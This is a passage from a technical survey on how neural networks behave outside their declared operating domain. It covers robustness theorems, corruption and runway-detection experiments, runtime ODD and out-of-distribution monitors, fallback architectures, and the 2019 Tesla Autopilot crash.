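The theorem requires that no two classes have scores that respond identically to the input within a region. The example network breaks this condition where x2 is greater than x1 and their sum is below 2, and there the confidence stays at 82 per cent however far the input moves within that region. Hein and colleagues consider such a case hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. A more important restriction is that the input space must be unbounded. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. It applies more naturally to a network that receives distances or speeds, although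 even there a sensor has a maximum reading.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit. Changing the network's design can prevent it. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples, become equally confident in every class far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class to an ordinary network, so that confidence in the original classes cannot become arbitrarily high. In ReLU networks, the extra class eventually dominates.

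The theorem also shows a limitation of Lipschitz certificates. If a network with a known constant L meets the theorem's conditions, the gap between its two highest scores grows with distance from the data. The certified radius is that gap divided by √2 × L, so it grows too. The certificates are therefore largest where the data provide the least evidence for the network's prediction. They are still true, because the predicted class is stable there, but they are no reason to believe that the class is correct.

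### Small violations with small effects

Control and software engineers have studied the same problem for systems whose assumptions about their surroundings may be wrong. A specification often has the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds", like a precondition and postcondition for behaviour over time. In *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, Tabuada and Neider (2015) point out that this form allows the system to do anything once the assumption fails, and that assumptions will inevitably fail because nobody knows the environment completely at design time. They want a "small" violation of the assumption to cause at most a "small" violation of the guarantee.

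To define "small" without asking engineers for extra numbers, they replace true and false by five values. For a requirement that something always be the case, such as "the lane markings are always visible", the values from best to worst are:

1. It is always the case.
2. It fails only finitely many times.
3. It holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often.
4. It holds only finitely many times.
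5. It never holds.

If the markings disappear only finitely many times, a lane-keeping system that meets the specification may leave its lane only finitely many times. The scale lets engineers keep their existing formulas, but it is too coarse for many safety arguments because one missed camera image and a million both count as "finitely many".

Other definitions measure size more directly. Tabuada and Neider describe two by Bloem and colleagues. One uses the ratio between how often the assumptions and the guarantees are broken, and the designer must supply functions that count errors. The other compares the number of broken assumptions with the number of broken guarantees. *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2013) requires that bounded disturbances have bounded effects and that the effects of an occasional disturbance disappear over time.

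In software engineering, Zhang, Garlan and Kang measure a system's robustness by the largest set of deviations in its environment's behaviour under which it still has a desired property, according to *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022). This resembles the search for the largest verifiable region, with behaviours in place of inputs. Later, in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), Zhang, Kapoor and Garlan search simulations for small deviations that make controllers, including ones trained by reinforcement learning, violate their requirements. Such a search can find a weakness but cannot prove that there is none.

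To apply any of these definitions to a network, a developer needs a measure of how far an input is outside D, a measure of how badly an output violates the property, and a proven relation between the two. A Lipschitz constant L provides all three when the output is a number. The score at distance d is at least m − L × d. Beyond a distance of m/L, this bound is negative, but it still limits how badly the output can violate the property. A developer can get a tighter relation by verifying a series of nested domains.

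| Distance beyond the square | Lowest score that the Lipschitz bound allows | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −3.5 | −2.5 |

If the score were the distance in metres from the edge of a lane, an engineer could use such a table to decide how wide the hard shoulder needs to be for the vehicle.

A class label has no natural scale of this kind, so people have to define one. Marzari and colleagues verify networks against a hierarchy of errors. In their example, a robot mistakes a "stop" sign for "yield", but both belong to a group of safety-critical signs, and the robot can respond to either by slowing down. A developer could require the exact sign throughout D and only the correct group in a strip around D. Existing verifiers can check these requirements as two properties with different preconditions.

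The measure of distance is harder to choose for camera images. If the ODD excludes sun heights below 5 degrees, a scene at 4.5 degrees is only just outside it, yet glare may change thousands of pixels by large amounts. The image is then far from D when measured in pixels, and m/L gives no useful guarantee. The developer can measure distance in degrees instead by putting an image-formation model in front of the network. If the combined network has a margin of 0.5 metres in its distance estimate, and the estimate's error changes by at most 0.2 metres per degree of sun height, the guarantee extends by 2.5 degrees. The image-formation model must then also be accurate below 5 degrees, even if its makers trained it only on conditions inside the ODD.

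Finally, the definitions from control engineering concern behaviour over time, so a property of single inputs is not enough to satisfy them. One image outside D may cause a steering error that puts the car where the next image is also outside D, so the effect of the disturbance grows instead of fading. Ruling this out requires a closed-loop analysis like Julian and Kochenderfer's, in which slight deviations from the assumed turn rates made a collision reachable.

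## What happens in experiments when networks receive inputs from outside their domain?

The strip around a domain that a margin and a Lipschitz constant can guarantee is usually thin, so most of what is known about larger departures comes from tests. These tests report results in different units, such as accuracy, reward or certified radius. The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical methods offers a common yardstick, the performance drop:

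drop = performance in expected conditions − performance in unexpected conditions.

The tester uses the same procedure and metric for inputs inside and outside the domain. If a detector finds 95 per cent of objects inside its domain and 88 per cent outside, the drop is 7 points. The draft would require the organisation to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case and existing knowledge. The network counts as robust in this respect if the drop is below the threshold, so this detector passes with a threshold of 10 points and fails with one of 5. Setting the threshold first stops a developer from measuring a drop of 7 points and then deciding that 8 is acceptable. The draft does not suggest any values, but the organisation has to justify its choice in writing.

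### Networks that agree beyond their training range

Networks trained for the same task from different random starting points can do equally well in training conditions and very differently elsewhere. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, try to pick out the ones that will still work. Their hypothesis is that correct networks resemble one another, while faulty networks are faulty in different ways. They choose a domain that extends beyond the training data and proceed as follows:

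1. Train several networks that differ only in their random seed, and keep those that do well in training conditions.
2. For each pair, find the largest difference between the two outputs anywhere in the domain. A verifier checks whether the difference can reach a value α, and a binary search raises or lowers α accordingly.
3. Give each network a disagreement score, which is the average of its largest differences from the other remaining networks.
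4. Remove the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, and repeat from step 3 until the scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds is over.

Suppose networks A and B differ by at most 1, A and C by at most 9, and B and C by at most 8. The scores are then 5 for A, 4.5 for B and 8.5 for C, so C goes first.

The experiments covered four tasks. In Cartpole, a network balances a pole on a moving cart. It trained on a platform extending 2.4 units either side of the centre, and the wider domain allowed positions up to 10 units away. In Mountain Car, a network drives a car out of a valley, and the new setting had a more distant goal and a car that started out rolling backwards. Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over an internet link. Its initial sending rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity in training and up to 8 times in the test. The arithmetic networks had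 to add the first two of ten numbers, which ranged from −10 to 10 in training and from −1,000 to 1,000 in the test.

The last column of the table gives the chance that a random selection of the same size would contain only successful networks.

| Task | Networks compared | Successful in the new conditions | Selected by agreement | Selected and successful | Chance for a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
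| Cartpole | 16 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | 16 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8.3% |

Every network the method selected succeeded, but it also discarded 15 of the 29 successful networks, so disagreement was a less reliable guide to failure. The arithmetic test was easier than it looks because its ten networks were the five best and five worst of 50.

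Tests in training conditions did not reveal these failures. In Mountain Car, the four networks that failed had all earned an average reward above 90 in training conditions, but their average was negative in the new setting.

Whether the networks succeeded also depends on how much error is acceptable. The three selected arithmetic networks had largest errors of 0.37 to 0.45 on sampled inputs from the training range, and 57 to 85 on samples from the wider range. The inputs were 100 times larger, and the largest errors grew by a factor of about 125 to 230. If an application needed sums correct to within 1, all three networks would fail on some inputs in the wider range.

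The verifier screened out failing networks more reliably than methods that need less computation. When Amir and colleagues instead estimated the largest differences from 1,000 random inputs, the method sometimes retained failing networks for Mountain Car and Aurora. A gradient search, which repeatedly changes the input to increase the difference, matched the verifier on 104 of 120 pairs of Aurora networks, but a failing network still survived under one of the three removal rules they tried.

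The verifier proves a limit on how much the networks disagree, but this does not make their outputs correct. Networks trained on the same data can share an error, and if a task has several good solutions, good networks may disagree. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single solution and gives no guarantee that the selected networks generalise. The method also requires knowing the range of the new inputs in advance.

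### Certified networks in fog and low contrast

Certified networks come with a guarantee for small changes to each image. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested how that guarantee holds up when the images themselves are degraded. They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network chooses the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the class cannot change within a straight-line distance of

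(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this certified radius is 0.32. The probabilities are estimates from 100,000 noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a proof from a sound verifier.

The degraded images came from a standard set of artificial corruptions introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). The set covers noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and networks are not supposed to train on it. The table shows the certified radius, averaged over five severities of each corruption, for networks trained with added noise. A misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero.

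| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | Share of clean value | ImageNet | Share of clean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 100% | 0.600 | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 97% | 0.342 | 57% |
| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 95% | 0.507 | 85% |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 95% | 0.419 | 70% |
| Snow | 0.394 | 85% | 0.148 | 25% |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | 82% | 0.174 | 29% |
| Fog | 0.187 | 41% | 0.013 | 2% |
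| Contrast | 0.137 | 30% | 0.027 | 5% |

On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the networks largely withstood noise, compression and brightness changes, but lost more than half of their average radius in fog and at altered contrast. On ImageNet, they lost almost all of it in those two conditions, and over 40 per cent even with noise. Networks trained with two more advanced methods had larger radii on clean CIFAR-10 images, but also lost more than half in fog.

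The original certificates remain true because the degraded images lie far outside the certified balls. Halving the contrast of a CIFAR-10 image moves every pixel value halfway towards the average. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the image moves a distance of 0.125 × √3,072, or about 6.9, which is 15 times the average certified radius.

The kind of change matters as well as the distance. Sun and colleagues added regular patterns to the images, all of length 4 but with different spacing. Fine patterns did little harm, but broad patterns, which change large areas together as fog does, reduced the average radius to below 0.3 for all three training methods. They attribute this to the training noise. Natural images contain little fine detail compared with broad shapes, so random noise alters the fine detail proportionally much more, and training mainly prepares the network for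 that kind of change. This does not fully explain the results, because the networks also performed well under brightness changes, which affect the whole image at once.

Training a network against small perturbations can make it less accurate on foggy images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that an ordinary network classified 90 per cent of foggy CIFAR-10 images correctly. Two other networks, one trained with noise and one trained on adversarial examples (images with small changes chosen to cause errors), both scored between 71 and 73 per cent. On images blurred as if by frosted glass, these two networks scored about 80 per cent and the ordinary one scored 57 per cent.

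Sun and colleagues reduced this weakness by training networks on images altered at all frequencies and rewarding consistent answers. The average certified radius on foggy images rose from 0.187 to 0.275 for CIFAR-10, but only from 0.013 to 0.039 for ImageNet. They expect networks certified by complete verifiers to have the same weakness, but did not test any.

Later studies do not always report each corruption separately. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports the average accuracy of adversarially trained networks, which have no certificates, over 19 corruption types. A network whose accuracy dropped sharply only in fog could still have a good average.

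### Runway detectors beyond their stated conditions

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have no operational design domain (ODD), so corruption experiments on them compare the corrupted images with the training distribution. Recent work on landing aids starts from a stated ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a runway detector for clear daylight and a cone of approach positions between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. They removed all training images taken from outside the cone. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there.

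The detector made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 simulated test images. Results for a monitor that rejects positions outside the cone imply error rates of about 19.6 per cent inside the cone and 22.4 per cent outside. Only about 450 images lay outside, so this difference of less than 3 points could be due to chance. The rate for outside the cone also combines positions just beyond it with any that were further away.

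Degrading the images had much larger effects. The table shows how many percentage points each corruption added to the overall error rate of 20.2 per cent.

| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4.0 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Frosted blur | 7.0 | 18.4 | 20.5 |
| Brightness | 7.9 | 24.9 | 40.3 |
| Defocus blur | 4.4 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 11.7 | 39.8 | 61.4 |

With a threshold of 10 points, the detector would count as robust to all three levels of fog, to small amounts of blur and brightness, and to no level of noise. Performance fell gradually in fog and steeply with defocus blur, where it dropped a further 17.5 points between the small and medium levels. But the levels have no physical unit, so a steep fall may only reflect a large increase in blur between two levels.

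Camera noise did the most damage and fog the least, although the ODD excludes fog and doesn't mention noise. Sun and colleagues found the reverse ranking for networks trained with noise. The two studies used different tasks and fog strengths, but the comparison suggests that a developer cannot tell which excluded conditions are dangerous without testing the particular network.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) examines a band just outside its ODD. The ODD covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway in good weather, with limits on the aircraft's angles. A runway falls in the band if at least one parameter exceeds its limit but none exceeds twice its limit. For example, at an airport with parallel runways, an aircraft lined up with one runway may be slightly outside the cone of the next.

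A detector trained to report only runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the band, or 57 per cent. A second detector, trained to report runways both inside and outside the ODD, found 95 per cent. The first figure is therefore poor evidence that the images were too hard, because the first detector had learned to treat such runways as background, and many of its misses may have resulted from that training. The results also give only one figure per detector for the whole band, so they don't show whether detection declined gradually or stopped at some angle.

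In the same study, a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from four other sources, even though all the images were within the same ODD, with the same permitted positions and weather.

Neither study used real images for these measurements. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real photographs, 200 taken by day and 200 at night, from eight airports not in the training data. They did not declare an ODD, but none of the real training images were taken at night. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, which combines how many runways a detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how well its boxes fit.

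| Training images | Day | Night | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.60 | 15.21 | 43.39 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 | 14.33 |
| Both of these sets, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 | 23.39 |

The detector trained on real daytime images lost about three quarters of its score at night. The test included no photographs from dusk, so it cannot show at what point between day and night the score fell.

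The table also shows a flaw in judging robustness by the performance drop alone. With a threshold of 20 points, the detector trained only on simulated images would count as robust and the one trained on the mixture would not, even though the mixture-trained detector scored higher both by day and by night. Its drop is larger only because it scored so much higher in daylight. A developer who uses the performance drop should therefore also set a minimum score for the unexpected conditions.

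### Gradual averages and abrupt failures

Most of these results are averages, which can change smoothly while individual results change suddenly. Suppose a detector finds the runway in ten scenes in clear weather, but loses it at a different fog density in each scene. If the ten densities are evenly spaced, the average detection rate falls steadily by 10 points at a time as the fog thickens, but in each scene the detector goes from success to failure in one step. In the test by Dario and colleagues, the heaviest fog added only 9.1 points to the error rate, but this means the network's output changed from correct to wrong on at least 200 images.

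Errors can also be concentrated on a few runways. If a test has 25 images of each of 40 runways, a drop of 5 percentage points is 50 images. These could be one or two images of most runways, which a system might tolerate by combining successive images, or every image of two runways, in which case an aircraft approaching either of them would get no detection.

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a method for finding the weather conditions at which a detector's average score crosses a required level. The method edits the weather in a fixed set of road scenes, runs the detector on them at selected weather combinations, and fits a surface that predicts the score at untested combinations. It chooses each new test to locate the boundary more precisely. A small prediction error near the required score can change whether a weather combination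 passes, while a larger error far from it may not. Because the boundary is based on the average over all the scenes, the detector can fail in one of them well before conditions reach the boundary.

Evidence about worst cases must come from individual failures or from proofs. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a simulated drive in which several extreme conditions occurred together and a tree blocked part of the view. The perception system broke down completely, which the paper reports as a sign that the car was far outside its ODD. But a network can also fail inside its ODD, and the reasoning is circular if the ODD is also meant to be drawn from such failures. The drive shows that a severe failure is possible under that combination of conditions. An average over separate conditions could not rule this out. The ISO/IEC draft would require tests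 of meaningful combinations as well as of single conditions.

Real data for such conditions are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a set of real road scenes in fog, has only 101 images. A detector that made no errors on 101 independent images could still have a true error rate as high as 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The paper adds that studies of bad weather usually report average precision, which summarises performance over many confidence thresholds. A detector in a car uses one threshold, and average precision does not show how many pedestrians it would miss at that threshold.

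## How does a system detect that it has left its domain, and what does it do then?

Networks keep producing outputs in conditions their designers excluded, and the tests at night and in fog show how poor those outputs can be. A proof does not detect this, because it assumes that every operational input lies in the declared domain D. A monitor checks that assumption while the system is running.

The safety argument then needs two things:

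1. Every operational input that the monitor accepts lies in D.
2. The system responds safely whenever the monitor rejects an input.

Checking whether an input lies in D is easy when D is a box of physical measurements. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, ten comparisons are enough to check whether the five inputs lie within their ranges, or within any smaller box on which a verifier has proved a property. The check is exact because the monitor tests the same numbers that the network receives. A monitor that accepted only photographs inside verified balls around reference images would reject almost every new photograph. Camera-based systems therefore rely on indirect checks, which may accept an image outside D.

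### Checking the conditions or checking the input

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions, such as altitude or rain intensity, with the declared ranges. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks the input itself, usually by measuring how closely it resembles the training data. The table shows how the two can give different results for a hypothetical drone whose ODD allows altitudes of 20 to 50 metres in clear daylight.

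| | Image resembles the training images | Image is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions inside the ODD | 40 m, clear daylight: no alarm | 40 m, clear daylight, smeared lens: alarm from the OOD detector only |
| Conditions outside the ODD | 52 m, clear daylight: alarm from the ODD monitor only | 80 m, at night: alarm from both |

The smeared lens is a novelty in EASA's sense, because the ODD has no parameter for it. The ODD monitor raises an alarm at 52 metres, although the picture hardly differs from one taken at 50. A cautious designer uses the network's output only if both monitors accept. This reduces missed exits but increases false alarms.

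An image can pass both checks and still lie outside the domain of a proof. For example, neither monitor tests whether the developer's image-formation model could have produced the image.

EASA's Objective DA-02 lists both ODD monitoring and the detection of OOD inputs among the requirements for a machine-learning component. Under EXP-05, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. A single measurement can be out of range, but a change of distribution shows up only over many inputs, so this objective also concerns slow drift. Further objectives cover monitoring the network's outputs and level of confidence, and recording the results.

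### An ODD monitor in flight

ODD monitors are simple enough for a program to write. The program that turns DLR's ODD files into monitors writes them in RTLola, a formal language for checking streams of sensor data. For each limit in the ODD, it writes a trigger, which is a condition that makes the monitor report a violation. In an example from Torens and colleagues, the upper altitude limit of 50 metres becomes

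`trigger alt > 230.0 "alt upper bound exceeded"`

The trigger's threshold is 180 metres higher than the ODD's limit because the ODD gives altitude above the ground, while the drone's log records it above sea level. The log also uses millimetres, so a developer has to convert the units. A second trigger at 225 metres above sea level gives an early warning when the drone is 45 metres above the ground. The same monitor can check a recorded log or run on board. Torens and colleagues tested it on logs from drone flights and from simulated flights in which a script pushed an airliner past its limits.

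A monitor of this kind checks the measured altitude, which may differ from the true one. If the altimeter can be wrong by 2 metres, a trigger at 50 metres lets the drone fly at 52, so the developer has to set the trigger at 48 to guarantee the 50-metre limit. If the altimeter fails, the monitor can't determine whether the drone is inside its ODD, and the system should stop relying on the network.

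DLR tested ODD monitoring on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) describes twelve flights over a German airfield in October 2022. An onboard network searched camera images for people on the landing site, with mannequins used in place of people. The limits on altitude, speed and angle were those of the drone's ODD described earlier, and the drone also had to stay inside marked zones of the airfield. Six flights broke these limits on purpose, with altitudes of 10, 15 or 80 metres, speeds of 15 metres per second, or a camera tilted by 45 degrees.

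The team labelled 587 randomly chosen images containing 684 objects.

| Images | Share of detections that were correct (precision) | Share of objects found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD only | 96% | 87% |

The difference is large partly because the excluded flights were so far outside the limits. A flight at 80 metres does not show whether detection already gets worse at 51 metres. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the error rate was less than 3 points higher outside the approach cone than inside it, so an ODD monitor would have removed few errors.

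The monitor raises recall by discarding images, not by finding more people, and a person in a discarded image remains undetected. The benefit is that the pilot knows not to rely on a result of "nobody there" for that image. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13 per cent of the objects. The drone could hover and take more pictures, but if the network misses someone in one image, it may well miss them in the next, almost identical one.

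### Recognising unfamiliar images

On the twelfth flight, the drone had three layers of transparent tape over its lens. It flew at a permitted height, speed and camera angle, so all the ODD monitor's measurements were in range. A separate OOD monitor calculated four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the grey values are) and the share of pixels that belong to edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edge value was at most 0.01 for the images blurred by the tape and at least 0.1 for the others, so any threshold in between separates them. The other three properties barely changed. The team had chosen all four after interviewing experts, and a different fault might not change any of them.

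This weakness is common to detectors that summarise an image in a few numbers. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, too many for most statistical tests to work well. An unusual summary shows that the image is unusual, but an unusual image can still have an ordinary summary. OOD tests therefore provide evidence but no definite yes or no, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), a report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean.

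Other detectors look at values inside the network. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build an activation-range monitor as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its training data and record the values of the neurons in one or more layers near the output.
2. For each class, take the correctly classified examples and group those with similar values.
3. Draw the smallest box around each group, so that each neuron has a lowest and a highest recorded value.
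4. In operation, accept the network's answer only if the new values fall inside a box for the class that the network has chosen. Otherwise, output "do not know".

In their small example, two neurons take values from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39 for one class. If the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts it when the values are 0.03 and 0.35, but rejects it when they are 0.03 and 0.45 because 0.45 is outside the second range. The box also contains combinations that never occurred in training, such as 0.04 with 0.39, which is why the grouping in step 2 helps.

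Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a data set, then tested them on all the classes to see whether pictures of the unknown ones would be flagged. A simpler approach, rejecting answers with low confidence, performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because the network often assigned nearly full confidence to unknown objects. The boxes detected novelties well and took less than a millisecond per image, but they required plenty of data. With fewer than 1,000 training images per traffic sign, the team had to use coarser groups and enlarge the boxes by 10 per cent.

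The monitor always accepts the examples used to build it, so a developer has to measure false alarms on new data. A value inside the box does not prove that the input is of a known kind, since an unknown object can produce the same values as a known one. The tests used unknown classes, so they do not show how well the method would detect fog, which does not change a runway's class.

Activation ranges also let the monitor check the exact condition that a proof assumes. A verifier can take the box formed by these ranges as its precondition and analyze the remaining layers of the network. If it proves a property for every point in the box, the property holds for every input that the monitor accepts, whatever the weather or the state of the lens. The property can concern only the output, for example that the steering angle stays below 10 degrees, so the proof doesn't establish that the angle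 is right for the road.

### When detection cannot be learned

Better detectors will not remove all these errors. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm that sees only in-distribution examples can learn to detect inputs from other distributions. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve. This must hold for every pair of distributions under consideration.

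If the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data can follow any pair of distributions, no nontrivial model can learn detection. This is because the distributions can overlap, so the same input can come from either. Suppose one kind of hazy image makes up 20 per cent of in-distribution images and 60 per cent of out-of-distribution images. If one image in ten is out of distribution, a hazy image is three times as likely to be in distribution (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 against 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06), and the detector should accept it. If half of all images are out of distribution, the odds are reversed (0.1 against 0.3), and the detector should reject it. The training examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which answer is better, however many it has.

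Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when inputs inside and outside the domain do not overlap. In that case, it is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the theorem gives little practical assurance because there are so many possible images that an algorithm might have to see a large share of the permitted ones first.

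Their positive results apply to more restricted problems. With suitable models, detection is learnable when a minimum distance separates the two kinds of input, as with handwritten digits and photographs of animals, but it may not be when they look alike. Detection is harder for a car whose ODD ends at "moderate fog", because images just inside and just outside the limit are almost the same. An ODD monitor with a visibility sensor may work better here than any analysis of the image.

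Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found similar limits for a measure that ignores how common OOD inputs are, and they again advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" notion of learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. This is of limited help to a safety argument, because a developer may not know when the data are sufficient.

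### How many exits may a monitor miss?

Suppose a system leaves its domain once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 5 per cent of these exits, and the network gives a hazardous output in 10 per cent of the missed ones. The rate of hazardous outputs is

10⁻³ × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or one in 200,000 hours. Certification guidance for large aeroplanes sets a target for each failure condition according to its worst effect. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins, a "hazardous" one may seriously injure or kill a few people on board, and a "catastrophic" one usually means the loss of the aircraft. The last two columns show how small the share of missed exits would have to be, with the other two numbers unchanged, and how many test exits in a row the monitor would have to catch to demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence.

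| Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Calculated rate compared with the target | Exits the monitor may miss | Test exits without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Half | 10% | 29 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 50 times too high | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 5,000 times too high | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

If a system leaves its domain once per 1,000 flight hours, observing 300,000 natural exits would take 300 million flight hours. Developers therefore have to stage most exits, as DLR did with the tape, and can stage only the kinds they think of.

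The 10 per cent is also uncertain. A detector that uses the network's own activations misses exits in which an unfamiliar input produces normal activations, and these may be the ones in which the network is confidently wrong. If half of the missed exits led to a hazardous output, the rate would rise to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A second monitor reduces the rate only by catching exits that the first misses. If two monitors each missed 5 per cent of exits independently, both would miss 0.25 per cent, but a single condition such as thin haze might cause both to fail.

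False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. The network in the DLR test processed up to 15 images per second. At that rate, an OOD detector that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images would raise 540 false alarms an hour, while a real exit from the domain occurs once in 1,000 hours. The designer can make the system wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts, but the network stays in control during the wait.

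The system's response to a detected exit must also be reliable. In the example, the monitor detects 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ exits per hour. If the response fails dangerously once in 1,000 times, these failures alone add almost 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly ten times the target for hazardous failures.

### Handing over control

For road vehicles, SAE J3016 calls the response to an ODD exit or a system failure the fallback. Its aim, if the vehicle can't continue the trip, is a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The level of automation determines who is responsible:

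- At Level 2, the driver supervises the system all the time and has to take over whenever necessary.
- At Level 3, the system asks a person to take over, who then drives on or stops the vehicle.
- At Level 4, the system reaches the minimal risk condition by itself.

If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres before the driver is in control. A Level 3 system therefore has to request a handover before it reaches the edge of its ODD, which is easy when the edge is a tunnel marked on a map but hard when it is a sudden cloudburst.

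ASTM International's aviation standard F3269 describes an architecture in which a complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. If a safety monitor detects that a limit has been exceeded, a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function. This design is meant to let engineers assure the monitor, switch and recovery function by conventional methods, even if they cannot assure the network that way.

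The standard's monitor checks the complex function's outputs, and Torens and colleagues propose adding ODD and OOD monitors for its inputs. They note that the standard leaves the switching thresholds to the user. Poor thresholds can make a system switch back and forth between the network and its fallback, for example when a drone hovers at the 50-metre limit. One remedy is to return control to the network only after the drone has descended to 45 metres. In DLR's design, the pilot is the fallback and sees a warning light, a count of recent exits and the camera image. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot during the flights, so the test provides no evidence about the response to a domain exit.

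Cima and colleagues are sceptical of relying on this architecture. They note that EASA does not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance, and they raise three objections:

- A safe recovery function may not exist. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but standing still on a runway may be more dangerous than moving.
- Recognising danger can be as hard as the original task. A monitor that has to spot other traffic on the runway may need a network of its own.
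- Even a perfect monitor only detects that the network has failed, and does not make it perform its function.

They conclude that a monitor with a fallback cannot generally replace guarantees for the network itself. The second objection is much weaker for an altitude limit, which takes two comparisons to check, than for a limit on what the camera may see. One taxiing system they describe combines both kinds of check. It stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far from the centre line, if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees with the network, or if an OOD detector rejects the images. Its developers did not count the OOD detector as a trusted component, so they did not rely on it to enforce safety.

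### A limit that the car did not enforce

Road type is among the easiest ODD attributes to monitor, because a satellite position and a map are usually enough. Tesla's instructions restricted the steering function of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to limited-access roads, but the company relied on drivers to observe that restriction. In a fatal crash at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 was using the function on a highway with cross traffic when a lorry pulled out of a farm to turn left across the car's path.

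The driver switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the collision, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for almost all of the last eight seconds. At 69 mph (111 km/h), it travelled about 240 metres in that time. Neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, as IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* reported. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died.

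The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Tesla contributed to the crash by designing a system that let the driver disengage from driving and by failing to restrict that system to the conditions it was designed for. It also faulted the US road safety regulator for having no way to verify that manufacturers build in adequate safeguards. After a similar crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had found that Autopilot's design allowed drivers to use it in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance.

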